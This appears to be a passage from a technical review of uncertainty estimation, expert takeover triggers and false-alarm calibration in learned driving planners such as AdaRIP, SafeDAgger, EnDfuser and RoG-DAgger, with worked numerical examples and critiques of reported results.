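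A simpler planner can take over immediately. It might only follow the lane and brake for obstacles, which are sensible rules at a roundabout as well as at a crossroads. But it still relies on the sensors and detection software to locate the lane and the obstacles. If either makes errors in an unfamiliar scene, the simple planner can fail along with the learned one.

Braking can also come too late. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) took scenes from CARLA just before a learned policy crashed and calculated whether the car would have escaped under PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that responds to danger mainly by braking fully. In the last second before the crash, 43 per cent of PDM-Lite's plans still led to a collision. The share was 30 per cent over the last two seconds, which implies about 11 per cent for the earlier second. PDM-Lite reads exact positions from the simulator,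 so a fallback with real sensors would probably do worse. The calculation also assumes that other vehicles do not react, which could make some crashes look less avoidable than they were.

Stopping works only if the car is safe where it stops, and in the middle of a junction it may not be. There, the expert planner of Zhong and colleagues also has the option of driving on at a quarter or half of the current speed. A stopped car also needs a way to start again. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the throttle for one second whenever the car has stood still for 2.5 seconds with no vehicle in front. With this rule, the share of test routes that ran out of time fell from 29 to 14 per cent, but the infraction score, where higher is better, also fell, from 0.77 to 0.67.

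Slowing down is the mildest response. EnDfuser, for example, has a braking rule based on the spread of its sampled trajectories. Slowing down does little harm if the alarm is false, and it gives a person or another planner more time. Reducing speed from 36 to 18 km/h increases the time to reach an obstacle 40 m away from four seconds to eight.

### Adaptive robust imitative planning

The version of RIP that asks for help is called adaptive robust imitative planning (AdaRIP). At each time step it works as follows:

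1. The ensemble finds the plan with the highest combined score.
2. It computes u(y), the variance of the members' log-densities for that plan.
3. If u(y) is no higher than a threshold τ, the car keeps the plan.
4. If u(y) is higher, AdaRIP asks the expert for a trajectory, which replaces the plan, and stores it together with the scene.
5. After each such query, AdaRIP updates the members on the stored examples.
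6. The controller carries out the first step of the chosen trajectory, and the process starts again.

Filos and colleagues say that any technique for learning from a few examples would work for the update. They reason that enough demonstrations should eventually remove epistemic uncertainty, because it is reducible.

The AdaRIP paper tests the method on the CARNOVEL tasks where RIP had done worst. The success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, though the paper shows this only in a plot, without exact numbers. It attributes the rise to the updated ensemble members, but it describes neither a control run in which the expert helps and the members never learn, nor a separate set of routes for testing the updated members. Part of the rise could therefore come from the expert's own driving or from learning those particular routes.

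The expert was CARLA's scripted autopilot, which can supply a trajectory on request and take or give up control at any simulation step. A human expert would have to drive for four seconds to provide a four-second trajectory, and could not take and return control several times a second. The experiment therefore tests whether the ensemble can learn from demonstrations that arrive on time, but not whether a person could take over safely at speed.

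Filos and colleagues acknowledge that AdaRIP needs many demonstrations and is prone to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills as it learns new ones. The algorithm as printed makes forgetting more likely because it updates the ensemble members only on the newly stored examples. After being updated on a series of roundabouts, they might handle ordinary crossroads less well.

The update can also stop the uncertainty warning too early. All the members learn from the same stored trajectories, so their scores are likely to converge in similar scenes whether or not they have learned the right behavior. If every stored trajectory left the roundabout at the first exit, the members might agree that an expert would take the first exit even when the route required the third.

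### Expert corrections in imitation learning

AdaRIP belongs to a family of methods that began with DAgger, which asks an expert to label every scene the learned policy reaches. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that this soon exhausts a human expert. The labels are also worse, because people steer badly when the car does not respond to their input.

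SafeDAgger trains a second network to predict when the driving policy's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. When it predicts that, the expert drives, and only those scenes are added to the training data. The threshold was a squared difference of 0.0025, or 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. At that threshold, about a fifth of the initial training scenes were classed as unsafe.

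Zhang and Cho tested SafeDAgger in TORCS, a racing simulator, with seven training tracks and three test tracks. The expert was a scripted controller with access to the simulator's exact state. The policy drove the test tracks perfectly even before any corrections when the second network could hand control to the expert, which drove 7 per cent of the time without traffic and 11 per cent with it. After three rounds of corrections, the policy drove perfectly on its own. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly, although it received the same number of new training examples, with 30,000 in each of the first two rounds and 10,000 in the last. Choosing the difficult scenes therefore seems to have made each label more useful.

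A version that predicted the steering difference one second ahead showed a similar trend. One second would give a person little time to notice the alarm and take the wheel. SafeDAgger's second network also uses image features computed by the driving policy. If those features don't capture something new on the road, the second network won't detect it either.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, brought ensembles into this family. They had used dropout for the same purpose in *DropoutDAgger* (2017), which included a simple driving experiment. In EnsembleDAgger, each network proposes an action, and the learner may carry out the average action only if it passes two tests:

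‖mean action − expert's action‖² ≤ τ and variance of the actions ≤ χ

The expert acts if the discrepancy exceeds τ or the doubt exceeds χ. Discrepancy is the distance between the learned policy's action and the expert's, and doubt is the spread among the networks' outputs.

The doubt and discrepancy tests catch different errors. Suppose three networks propose steering values of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, and the expert would steer at 0.30. The variance is only 0.0003, so the networks pass the doubt test, but the squared discrepancy between their average and the expert's value is 0.032. A limit of 0.01 on the squared discrepancy would catch this shared error, which no measure of disagreement among the networks can detect. Now suppose the networks propose −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6, and the expert would steer at 0.1. The average matches the expert's value only by chance, and the variance of 0.17 shows how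 widely the networks disagree.

Menda and colleagues tested the method on balancing a simulated pendulum, not on driving, and used ten networks. They set the limits so that each test, used alone, let the learner act in the same number of states. The doubt test let it act mainly near states it had seen in training, while the discrepancy test also let it act in scattered states where it agreed with the expert by chance, many of them dangerous. The learner trained with the doubt test could balance the pendulum from far more starting positions.

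They also trained five networks to control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. When the doubt test and the discrepancy test lowered the combined score of learner and expert by the same amount, the doubt test produced a better learner. Using both tests made the combined system more cautious and raised its score, but it improved the learner at only one of the five pairs of limits, and only slightly. HalfCheetah has no crashes to count, so the score is an indirect measure of safety.

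An expert must be available at every step, because the discrepancy test needs the expert's action for comparison and the expert must act whenever the doubt test fails. *CubeDAgger* (2025), which builds on EnsembleDAgger, states this requirement in its set-up. This works for training with a scripted expert, but a car driving without an expert could apply only the doubt test.

Menda and colleagues give no method for choosing the two limits, though they cite later work by Kelly and colleagues that calibrated them with human drivers on a real vehicle. They also acknowledge that their approach treats familiar states as safe. If an expert often has to pass close to danger, for example through a narrow gap between parked cars, the networks could agree closely where a small steering error would cause a crash.

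### Takeover training in 2025 and 2026

Recent work on end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a plan or controls, again collects expert corrections. It mostly detects trouble by checking for collisions rather than measuring uncertainty. In *TakeAD*, the expert, PDM-Lite, runs alongside the learned policy and takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if the policy's steering differs from its own by more than 0.2. Liu and colleagues then train the policy to imitate the takeovers, and afterwards apply preference optimisation, which makes the expert's action more probable relative to the one the policy would have chosen.

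The share of Bench2Drive routes that the policy completed on time without violations rose from 25 to 41 per cent over several rounds, levelling off after the fourth. In a comparison of training methods, the policy reached 30 per cent with imitation alone and 35 per cent when preference optimisation was added. It apparently learned more when training also discouraged its own mistakes. AdaRIP's update, as described, does not do this.

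*RoG-DAgger*, from Volkswagen's software company CARIAD and the Technical University of Berlin, collects data in two separate runs. In one run, the expert takes over after a failure, such as a collision or a red-light violation. In the other, it takes over when a collision is less than about 1.5 seconds away and a calculation predicts that braking alone will not prevent it. In both runs, the expert also takes over if the car has been stuck for a long time.

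| Method | Condition for a takeover | Type of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| AdaRIP | Members disagree about the chosen plan | Uncertainty |
| SafeDAgger | A network expects the steering to differ from the expert's | Predicted error |
| EnsembleDAgger | Networks' actions vary too much, or their average is too far from the expert's | Uncertainty or measured error |
| TakeAD | The expert expects a collision, or the steering differs from the expert's | Predicted failure or measured error |
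| RoG-DAgger | An infraction, a collision that braking will not prevent, or a stuck car | Actual or predicted failure |

The collision triggers are hard to transfer to a real vehicle because PDM-Lite relies on exact positions from the simulator. A car can compute u(y) from its own sensors without an expert. Disagreement can also rise before any collision is forecast, such as at the entrance to an unfamiliar roundabout. However, disagreement is less directly tied to harm than a collision forecast is, and it may be high in a scene the car would have handled well.

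Zhong and colleagues deliberately let the policy drive until a crash is nearly unavoidable, because taking over earlier would record fewer of its mistakes. This is useful for training in a simulator but would be reckless with passengers. About 38 per cent of the data they collected from takeovers before a predicted collision came from cases in which the search found no plan that avoided the collision.

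Zhong and colleagues' training raised the success rate of SimLingo, a camera-based driving model, from 67 to 74 per cent on Bench2Drive. On another benchmark, Fail2Drive, it rose from 55 to 66 per cent in unfamiliar scenarios but hardly changed in the familiar versions. To limit forgetting, they mixed three parts of new data with one part of the original data. AdaRIP's printed algorithm lacks this safeguard.

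When PDM-Lite was the expert and took over only after infractions or when the car was stuck, the success rate was 67 per cent, no better than before training. The full method uses a different expert and different triggers. With that expert but without the predictive trigger, the success rate was 70 per cent. The full method succeeded on about eight more of the 220 routes, which is modest evidence that earlier takeovers helped. None of these experiments tested disagreement as a trigger, so it is unknown whether adding it would have improved the training data.

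### Thresholds and false alarms

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but misses more dangers. Suppose one four-second window in 10,000 is dangerous, and the alarm goes off in 90 per cent of dangerous windows and 1 per cent of safe ones. In 10,000 windows, or about 11 hours of driving, the driver would hear about 100 false alarms, roughly one every seven minutes. Only about one alarm in 112 would be real.

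Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed dangers. If the scores of safe and dangerous windows both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the figures above imply that their averages are 3.6 standard deviations apart. Reducing false alarms to one per danger would then lower the detection rate to about 46 per cent.

Even this example assumes a far better detector than ensembles have proved to be in tests. On damaged nuScenes scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues' mixed ensemble could detect somewhat more than half of the damaged scenes for most kinds of damage, at a threshold that also flagged a quarter of ordinary scenes. Flagging a quarter of ordinary windows would mean a false alarm every 16 seconds on average.

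False alarms may come in clusters because u(y) depends on a scene that changes slowly. One odd junction might set off several alarms in a row and then none for an hour, so there would be fewer separate interruptions than alarms. Engineers can also require the alarm condition to persist. *RoG-DAgger* does this when the predicted collision is between 1 and 1.5 seconds away, taking over only if its search finds an escape in two of four consecutive frames. This requirement filters out brief errors but shortens the warning time, and it does not help when a harmless scene keeps the score high.

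The acceptable number of false alarms depends on the response. If one alarm in 112 is real and the response always prevents the crash, responding is worthwhile when a crash is more than about 112 times as bad as an unnecessary response. Slowing slightly on an empty street easily meets this condition, but stopping in a motorway lane may not, because the stop can itself cause a crash. A vehicle could therefore use a low uncertainty threshold for slowing down and a higher one for stopping or calling a person.

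Filos and colleagues set AdaRIP's threshold on validation data to reach a chosen rate of missed dangers. The rate of false alarms, and therefore the number of queries, then depends on how well the score separates safe scenes from dangerous ones. They report neither rate. Too many queries would matter little if an autopilot answered them, but a person would soon tire of them or start to ignore them.

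### What calibration can guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for choosing a threshold from held-out data with a guaranteed error rate. It works with any score and any network. To limit false alarms to a rate δ, engineers compute the score on n ordinary scenes that they did not use for training, and sort the results from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position

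⌈(1 − δ)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 scenes and δ = 0.01, this is the 990th score. The probability that a new ordinary scene exceeds it is at most 1 per cent.

The same calculation can limit missed dangers if engineers have scores from before real failures. If they have 50 crashes, as Filos and colleagues did in their warning test, and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the chance of missing the next crash is 5/51, or just under 10 per cent. But this is an average over all the sets of 50 crashes they might have collected. For the one threshold they obtain, the long-run miss rate could well be anywhere between 3 and 19 per cent, which covers 95 per cent of cases.

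Guaranteeing at most one false alarm in 10,000 windows requires at least 9,999 calibration windows. They cannot all come from one long drive, because neighbouring windows resemble each other and the guarantee holds only if scenes are interchangeable.

Conformal prediction does not make a score informative. If the score u(y) had no relation to danger, a threshold that caught 90 per cent of dangerous windows would also flag about 90 per cent of safe ones. The guarantee on missed dangers would still hold, but the alarm would not help distinguish dangerous windows from safe ones.

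The main weakness for RIP is that the guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration scenes and the new scene doesn't depend on their order. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. A threshold calibrated on crossroads still limits false alarms at similar crossroads, but it guarantees no limit on missed dangers at a roundabout. Collecting roundabout crashes for calibration would solve the problem for roundabouts, but engineers could then also train on roundabouts, and the guarantee still wouldn't cover the next unfamiliar road.

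AdaRIP also breaks exchangeability because each update changes the ensemble members and their scores. A threshold calibrated for the original ensemble may therefore not suit the updated one, so engineers would have to recalibrate it regularly on scenes they had not used for the updates.

Robust conformal prediction allows a limited shift in the data distribution. *Robust Conformal Prediction for Adaptive Motion Planning Among Interactive Agents* (Prashar, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, applies it to other drivers who react to the vehicle's plan. Ordinary conformal prediction puts a region around each predicted trajectory, and the planner must avoid that region. When another vehicle behaves differently from those in the training data, the method switches to a robust region that is valid as long as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new and old distributions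 stays below a bound.

Even a small shift in the data can weaken a guarantee. Suppose an alarm misses 10 per cent of dangers on the calibration data. If the new distribution diverges from the old one by 0.044, the miss rate can rise to 20 per cent, and at 0.51 it can reach 50 per cent. For normally distributed scores with a fixed spread, these divergences correspond to moving the average by 0.3 and 1.0 standard deviations. To keep the miss rate at 10 per cent despite such shifts, engineers would have to lower the threshold and accept more false alarms.

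Engineers also have to know the bound. Prashar estimates the shift while the vehicle is driving, which is possible when the shift comes from the reactions of nearby cars. For a type of road that nobody has recorded, engineers have no data to estimate the divergence in advance, and the vehicle may have only a few seconds of observations before it must act.

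## Estimating uncertainty without several trained networks

An ensemble of K driving policies takes K times as much computation to train as one policy, and every member must process each new set of sensor data in the vehicle. In *Mimir*, Xing, Zheng and colleagues (2025) object that using several models, as Filos and colleagues do, makes deployment significantly more expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for uncertainty scores that need only one network, or one network with a small addition. These scores take less computation, but most of them measure something other than disagreement between separately trained policies.

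### Many trajectories from one diffusion planner

EnDfuser, the planner Wintel and colleagues built, receives a camera image, a LIDAR scan, the car's speed and the next point on its route. A perception network turns these into features. The diffusion planner then turns each of 128 different patterns of random noise into a trajectory of eight positions over two seconds. The second and fourth positions are half a second apart, so twice the distance between them gives the trajectory's implied speed. The uncertainty score is the variance of the 128 speeds.

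The score does not include steering, partly because the route points largely determine where the car should go. The car follows one of the 128 trajectories, picked at random, so EnDfuser uses the samples only as a warning, whereas robust imitative planning (RIP) uses its members' scores to find a better plan. An optional safety rule sets the target speed to zero whenever the variance exceeds a threshold λ.

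The best variance threshold in the tests was 0.4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.63 m/s. If most of the 128 samples continue at 5 m/s (18 km/h) and the rest stop, three stopping samples are enough to make the car brake. At 1.5 m/s, it takes 30. A fixed threshold is therefore much more sensitive at higher speeds, and Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that speed variance may not suit a wider range of speeds.

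The extra samples add very little computing time because a graphics card processes them in parallel. EnDfuser runs at 29.0 frames a second with 128 trajectories and at 29.8 with one. TransFuser++, the planner that supplied its perception network, runs at 33.3. Denoising steps add more time because they must run one after another, and 16 steps reduce the rate to 15.1 frames a second. EnDfuser needs only two steps because its network predicts the finished trajectory directly. A version that predicted the noise needed at least ten to drive equally well.

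### What the braking rule achieved

Wintel and colleagues tested the rule on two CARLA benchmarks. For LAV, they trained the planner without data from Town02 and Town05 and tested it in those towns. Longest6 has 36 routes, averaging about 1.5 km, in the same six towns as the training data, with denser traffic. The driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction.

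| Benchmark | Rule | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collisions per km | Timeout rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAV | None | 76.4 | 98.7% | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV | λ = 0.4 | 78.1 | 98.9% | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| LAV | λ = 0.3 | 77.1 | 98.7% | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Longest6 | None | 62.6 | 91.8% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6 | λ = 0.4 | 61.9 | 90.1% | 1.02 | 0.20 |
| Longest6 | λ = 0.3 | 61.6 | 91.6% | 1.11 | 0.17 |

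The improvement on LAV is 1.7 points (not 1.7 per cent, as the paper reports) and could easily be chance. Each figure averages 27 evaluations, nine for each of three trained models, with a standard deviation of four or five points. Even if all 27 were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. The planner also reached 78.1 without the rule when it used four denoising steps instead of two, running at 26 frames a second.

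On Longest6, the rule reduced collisions from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but more routes ran out of time and the driving score fell slightly. Lowering the threshold to 0.3, which should make the car brake more often, resulted in 1.11 collisions per kilometre, no better than without the rule.

Another figure makes the reduction in collisions hard to explain. According to the paper, the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001 per cent of about 700,000 frames from a Longest6 evaluation, which is fewer than seven frames, or about a third of a second in ten hours of driving. Braking so briefly could hardly prevent about four collisions, which is the reduction implied by the lower rate over the whole benchmark. Either the percentage is a misprint, perhaps for a fraction of 0.001, or most of the reduction is due to chance.

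Wintel and colleagues also tested whether the rule helped only by making the car slower. When they reduced LAV's speed everywhere instead, the larger of two reductions improved the driving score about as much as the rule did, but caused more timeouts. This suggests the rule's braking is at least better timed than a uniform slowdown.

They inspected the 100 situations with the highest variance in one Longest6 evaluation. The car was interacting with other road users in 83 of them, and the researchers saw no clear cause in the other 17. Seven of the 100 involved a collision. At the average rate, the car would have hit other vehicles about 55 times in the whole evaluation, so the 100 situations probably included only about one in eight of its collisions. In one crash that the paper describes, the car changed lanes during a right turn and hit the vehicle beside it, and the variance did not rise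 beforehand.

### Samples from one model and disagreement between models

All 128 of EnDfuser's trajectories come from one trained network. If several networks each generated samples, the variance of all the speeds would have two parts:

total variance = average variance within each network + variance of the networks' means

With a single network, the second part of the variance is always zero. Suppose one network predicts a speed of about 8 m/s in a scene and another predicts 5 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s. Each network's variance is 0.09, well below EnDfuser's threshold. The variance of their pooled samples is 2.34, of which 2.25 comes from the difference between their means. A car with only the first network would not brake, although a comparison with the second would have shown that the first network's prediction might be wrong.

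The spread within one network mainly reflects aleatoric uncertainty, and training does not ensure that the spread widens on an unfamiliar road. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that variance alone cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For example, scenes just after a crash are unlike anything in the training data, which contain no infractions. A person can recognise these scenes by eye, but cannot tell from the variance alone that they are unfamiliar.

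Some of the spread comes from the training set-up. When a trajectory extends past the next route point, the network has no instruction about where to go, and its samples fan out sideways. This does not affect the speed score, because the score uses only the first second of each trajectory.

### A second network that measures familiarity

Pustynnikov and Eremeev used a second network to estimate epistemic uncertainty in their entry to the 2021 Shifts challenge. Both networks receive the scene as lines that describe lanes, crossings and the past movement of road users. The first predicts up to five trajectories, with a confidence for each. The second encodes the scene separately and ends in an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows with distance from its training examples. The method needs only a single pass through each network per request.

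The uncertainty score for scene x is

U(x) = Φᵀ Σ Φ

where Φ is a list of 2,048 features of the scene and Σ is a matrix that describes how little the training scenes determine the effect of each combination of features. In a simplified version with one feature of value 1, the score is 1/(0.1 + n), where n is the number of training scenes with that feature. The score is 10 if no training scene has the feature, 0.91 if one has it and about 0.001 if a thousand do. Two possible exits at a familiar junction therefore don't raise the score.

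This works only if the encoder gives unfamiliar scenes features unlike those of the training scenes. If it produces much the same features for a roundabout as for a crossroads, the variance stays low. To help keep distances in feature space meaningful, the method uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between scenes. But Pustynnikov and Eremeev describe adding only one such layer, after the encoder, so it cannot restore a difference that the encoder has already removed.

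Their retention area was about a quarter of the RIP baseline's, mostly because their predictions were more accurate. Their comparison of two predictors supports this. With the simpler predictor, the average error (corrected negative log-likelihood) was 17.0 and the retention area was 2.94. The better predictor reduced these to 15.6 and 2.62. The area divided by the error was 0.17 in both cases, close to the baseline's 0.16.

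Pustynnikov and Eremeev trained their entry with comparatively little compute, using one graphics card and half of the data. Its score was designed to measure familiarity, but it detected new cities barely better than chance, much like the RIP ensembles of Malinin and colleagues.

### Training a network to recognise its errors

Kose and colleagues kept RIP's networks and its uncertainty score but changed the training. Their added loss sorts predictions into four groups: accurate and certain (LC, for low error), accurate and uncertain (LU), inaccurate and certain (HC, for high error), and inaccurate and uncertain (HU). It is

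L = −log [ (n_LC + n_HU) / (n_LC + n_LU + n_HC + n_HU) ]

The loss is zero when every accurate prediction is certain and every inaccurate one is uncertain. A plain count would provide no gradient for training, so each n is a sum of weights that change smoothly with the error and the certainty.

For vehicle prediction, Kose and colleagues set the boundaries at an error of 1.6 m and a certainty of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose one prediction has an error of 0.4 m and another an error of 4 m, and the network gives both a certainty of 0.9. The first adds 0.72 to n_LC and the second adds 0.87 to n_HC, so the loss is 0.79. If the certainty of the second prediction falls to 0.3, that prediction counts toward n_HU instead and the loss falls to zero.

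The loss can improve the uncertainty score while making the predictions less accurate. In its basic form, it reduced a single behavioural cloning (BC) network's retention area from 0.416 to 0.355, but raised its average error, weighted by confidence, from 1.48 m to 1.88 m. Kose and colleagues then gave accurate and certain predictions three times the weight. This reduced the error to 1.46 m and the retention area to 0.330.

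In the same study, the added loss reduced the retention area more than using an ensemble of three networks did. Dividing the area by the average error gives 0.28 for one standard network, 0.27 for three, 0.23 for one with the added loss and 0.24 for three with it. The added loss therefore improved the ranking of errors, while the extra networks mainly reduced the errors themselves.

The added loss also helped under shift, reducing the retention area for a single Deep Imitative Model (DIM) by 19 per cent in the (probably milder) shifted scenes, compared with 22 per cent in familiar ones.

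### Uncertainty about the road

A planner can also use uncertainty from an earlier part of the system. *SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the uncertainty in the camera system's output at each pixel of an overhead map. For every pixel and class, such as road or pavement, the network predicts a mean score and a standard deviation. The system draws several sets of random scores from these distributions, converts each set into probabilities and averages them. It then adds up the probabilities of the classes where a car may drive to get p, the probability that the pixel is drivable.

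A wide spread usually brings p closer to one half. If the evidence for "drivable" over "not drivable" has a mean of 2 on the logarithmic scale, p is 0.88 without any spread and about 0.78 with a standard deviation of 2. The system then computes

S = p(1 − H) + 0.5H

where H is the entropy of p in bits, from 0 for a certain pixel to 1 for a completely ambiguous one. A pixel with p = 0.9 has a score of 0.71, and one with p = 0.6 has a score of 0.50. A diffusion-based planner proposes several trajectories, and the lowest S along each one influences its chance of selection. The system discards any trajectory that crosses a pixel it classes as non-drivable.

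S rises whenever p rises, so ranking trajectories by S gives the same order as ranking them by p. The entropy term can therefore change the choice only by shifting the balance between the map score and the planner's own preference for a trajectory. The predicted spread can have a larger effect because it changes p itself.

Ryu and colleagues tested the system on difficult and safety-critical scenes from NAVSIM. Adding the uncertainty raised the extended NAVSIM score from 66.55 to 69.19. When training also included a term that encourages the car to follow its lane, the score rose from 67.78 to 69.74. DiffusionDrive, which also uses LIDAR, scored 66.24. The reported percentages change in steps of about 0.18, which suggests roughly 560 scenes. The paper gives no error margins.

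The type of map also mattered. When the system described road boundaries as lines and estimated uncertainty about them, it scored 59.02, slightly below the 59.70 of the same camera system without uncertainty estimates.

The method captures aleatoric uncertainty from causes such as occlusion, distance and bad weather. Ryu and colleagues leave uncertainty about the model to future work. They test on hard scenes but do not hold out a city or road type, so they do not test whether the map's estimated uncertainty rises on unfamiliar roads.

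### Uncertainty about the goal

*Mimir* applies the same idea to the goal point, the place where the car should be in four seconds. A network picks a point from a list of 8,192, then predicts a corrected position μ and a spread b for each coordinate. It uses a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its loss for a true coordinate v is

log(2b) + |v − μ| / b

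If the goal is typically 2 m off in scenes of a certain kind, the average loss is lowest at b = 2 m, so the network learns the size of error to expect. Another small network turns b into a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the map features at the goal before they reach the diffusion planner. The planner can then rely less on an uncertain goal, whereas in RIP engineers set the goal term's tolerance by hand.

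Xing and colleagues measured each addition on Navhard, which combines 450 real frames with 5,462 synthetic ones that continue the scenes from altered positions.

| Version | Extended NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 28.9 |
| With a goal point | 31.1 |
| With a goal point and Gaussian spread | 31.1 |
| With a goal point and Laplace spread | 33.3 |
| Full system | 34.6 |

(These scores are not comparable with those of Ryu and colleagues, who used a different selection of scenes. DiffusionDrive scored 66.24 there and 28.9 here.)

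The Laplace spread added 2.2 points and the Gaussian spread added nothing. Xing and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable training with the Gaussian, which penalises large errors by their square. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the value of uncertainty, because the network that predicts the spread also corrects the goal's position. Testing the corrected position with a constant spread would separate the two effects.

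*The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (2026) examines uncertainty about what kind of road user the perception system has detected. It tests two very similar trajectory predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, with the same planner on nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded and simulated driving. Only HAICU takes this class uncertainty as an input, so a difference in driving is easier to attribute to that input.

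The full version of *Mimir* runs its slower goal network on every second frame and extrapolates the goal in between. The goal part runs at 21 frames a second, compared with 13 for GoalFlow, a similar planner. The uncertainty and extrapolation modules together take 3.6 milliseconds.

Xing and colleagues interpret the results on synthetic scenes as robustness to distribution shift. They write that the system complies better with the driving direction in these scenes than in the real ones, but their table gives 89.3 for synthetic scenes and 99.7 for real ones. The system's lead over DiffusionDrive did grow, from 0.4 to 3.2 points. The altered positions are a relevant kind of shift because they resemble those a car reaches after small mistakes, but they don't test whether b rises on a new type of road.

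### Several heads on one encoder

The substitute closest to an ensemble of separate networks is a single encoder with several heads, which are small output networks that share the encoder's features. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses this design in a driving policy that learns by trial and error in CARLA.

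The network receives a camera image, a LIDAR grid and the car's speed and acceleration. For each possible acceleration command, every head predicts a range of total future rewards, from bad outcomes to good ones. The heads train on different subsets of the driver's experience.

The system computes two scores from these predictions. For the epistemic score, it averages each head's predictions over the bad outcomes of a command, takes the variance between heads, and averages that variance over all commands. For the aleatoric score, it averages the heads' predictions for each bad outcome of the chosen command, then takes the variance across those outcomes. Suppose two heads both predict rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for the chosen command's three worst outcomes. The variance between heads for that command is zero, and the aleatoric score is 0.027. If one head instead predicts 0.1 for all three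 outcomes and the other predicts 0.5, the variance between heads is 0.04 and the aleatoric score is zero.

During training, a scripted expert takes over for a few steps when either score is high. Abouelazm and colleagues tested the trained driver, without the expert, at three junctions it had not seen. In fairly dense traffic, it succeeded in 73.5 per cent of runs, against 67.0 per cent for a standard driver trained without an expert. In the densest traffic, the figures were 60.7 and 55.3 per cent. The margins are about three to seven points, based on three training runs with three evaluations each.

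These gains do not show how much the uncertainty scores contributed, because the standard driver received no help and the study included no comparison in which the expert took over equally often but at random times. The length of each takeover mattered. When the expert took over for only one step at a time, success was 67.3 per cent, almost the same as without an expert.

Abouelazm and colleagues also used aleatoric uncertainty as a safety rule after training, stopping the car whenever the uncertainty exceeded the 90th percentile of its values on validation runs. With this rule, the best driver's success rate rose from 73.5 to 76 per cent. Another version, which measured the heads' disagreement differently, reached 71 per cent with the rule, below the 72.6 per cent it had reached without the rule in one training configuration. The researchers did not test the heads' disagreement as a warning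 after training. The task also requires little knowledge of road shape, because a separate controller steers along the route and the network sets only the acceleration.

Heads on a shared encoder all receive the same features, so if the encoder leaves out a detail that makes a junction unusual, their disagreement cannot reflect it. Separately trained encoders may leave out different details.

Sharing one perception network among several planners can save a lot of time when perception takes up most of the computing time. EnDfuser's frame rates imply that each denoising step takes about 2.3 milliseconds, so the two steps it uses take 4.6 of the 34 milliseconds per frame. Five separately trained diffusion planners on one perception network would therefore take about 53 milliseconds, or 19 frames a second, while five complete copies would manage about six frames a second. Wintel and colleagues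 did not build the shared-perception version, so it is unknown how much its five planners would disagree on a new road.

### Cost and evidence compared

| Method | Networks trained | Cost per decision | What the score measures | Evidence under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies (RIP) | K | K encoder passes, and K scores per candidate | Disagreement about a trajectory | Crash warnings on new simulated roads, shown only in a plot |
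| Samples from one diffusion planner | 1 | 128 samples in one batch, 3% fewer frames a second than one sample | Spread of planned speeds | Two unseen CARLA towns, with a gain that may be chance |
| Gaussian-process network | 2 | One pass through each | Distance from training scenes | New cities, detected barely better than chance |
| Error-aligned loss | 1 | Same as one standard network | Likelihood, trained to follow error | New cities, with errors ranked better |
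| Uncertain road map | 1 | One pass, plus random draws for the map | Ambiguity about where the car can drive | Hard scenes, but no new region |
| Uncertain goal point | 2 (goal and planner) | About 4 ms for uncertainty and extrapolation | Expected error of the goal | Synthetic scenes from altered positions |
| Heads on a shared encoder | 1 encoder, several heads | One encoder pass and several small heads | Disagreement between heads, and spread of rewards | Three unseen junctions, with no separate test of the score |

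Only the error-aligned loss has been compared directly with separately trained networks that otherwise share its design and data. One network trained with the loss ranked its errors better than an ensemble of three standard networks ranked theirs. But all of these networks predicted other vehicles' movements, and the ensemble's uncertainty score was the likelihood-based U rather than u(y), the disagreement about one trajectory. The challenge results also include both the Gaussian-process entry and a RIP ensemble, but the two used different predictors and inputs.

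None of the driving studies compares its uncertainty score with disagreement between separately trained policies. Wintel and colleagues say they have not yet compared EnDfuser even with established single-model methods such as Gaussian mixtures. But they trained each version of EnDfuser from three random seeds. Without further training, those three networks could be run on the same scenes to measure both the spread within each network and the disagreement between them. Comparing both measures with the recorded crashes would show which better predicts crashes.
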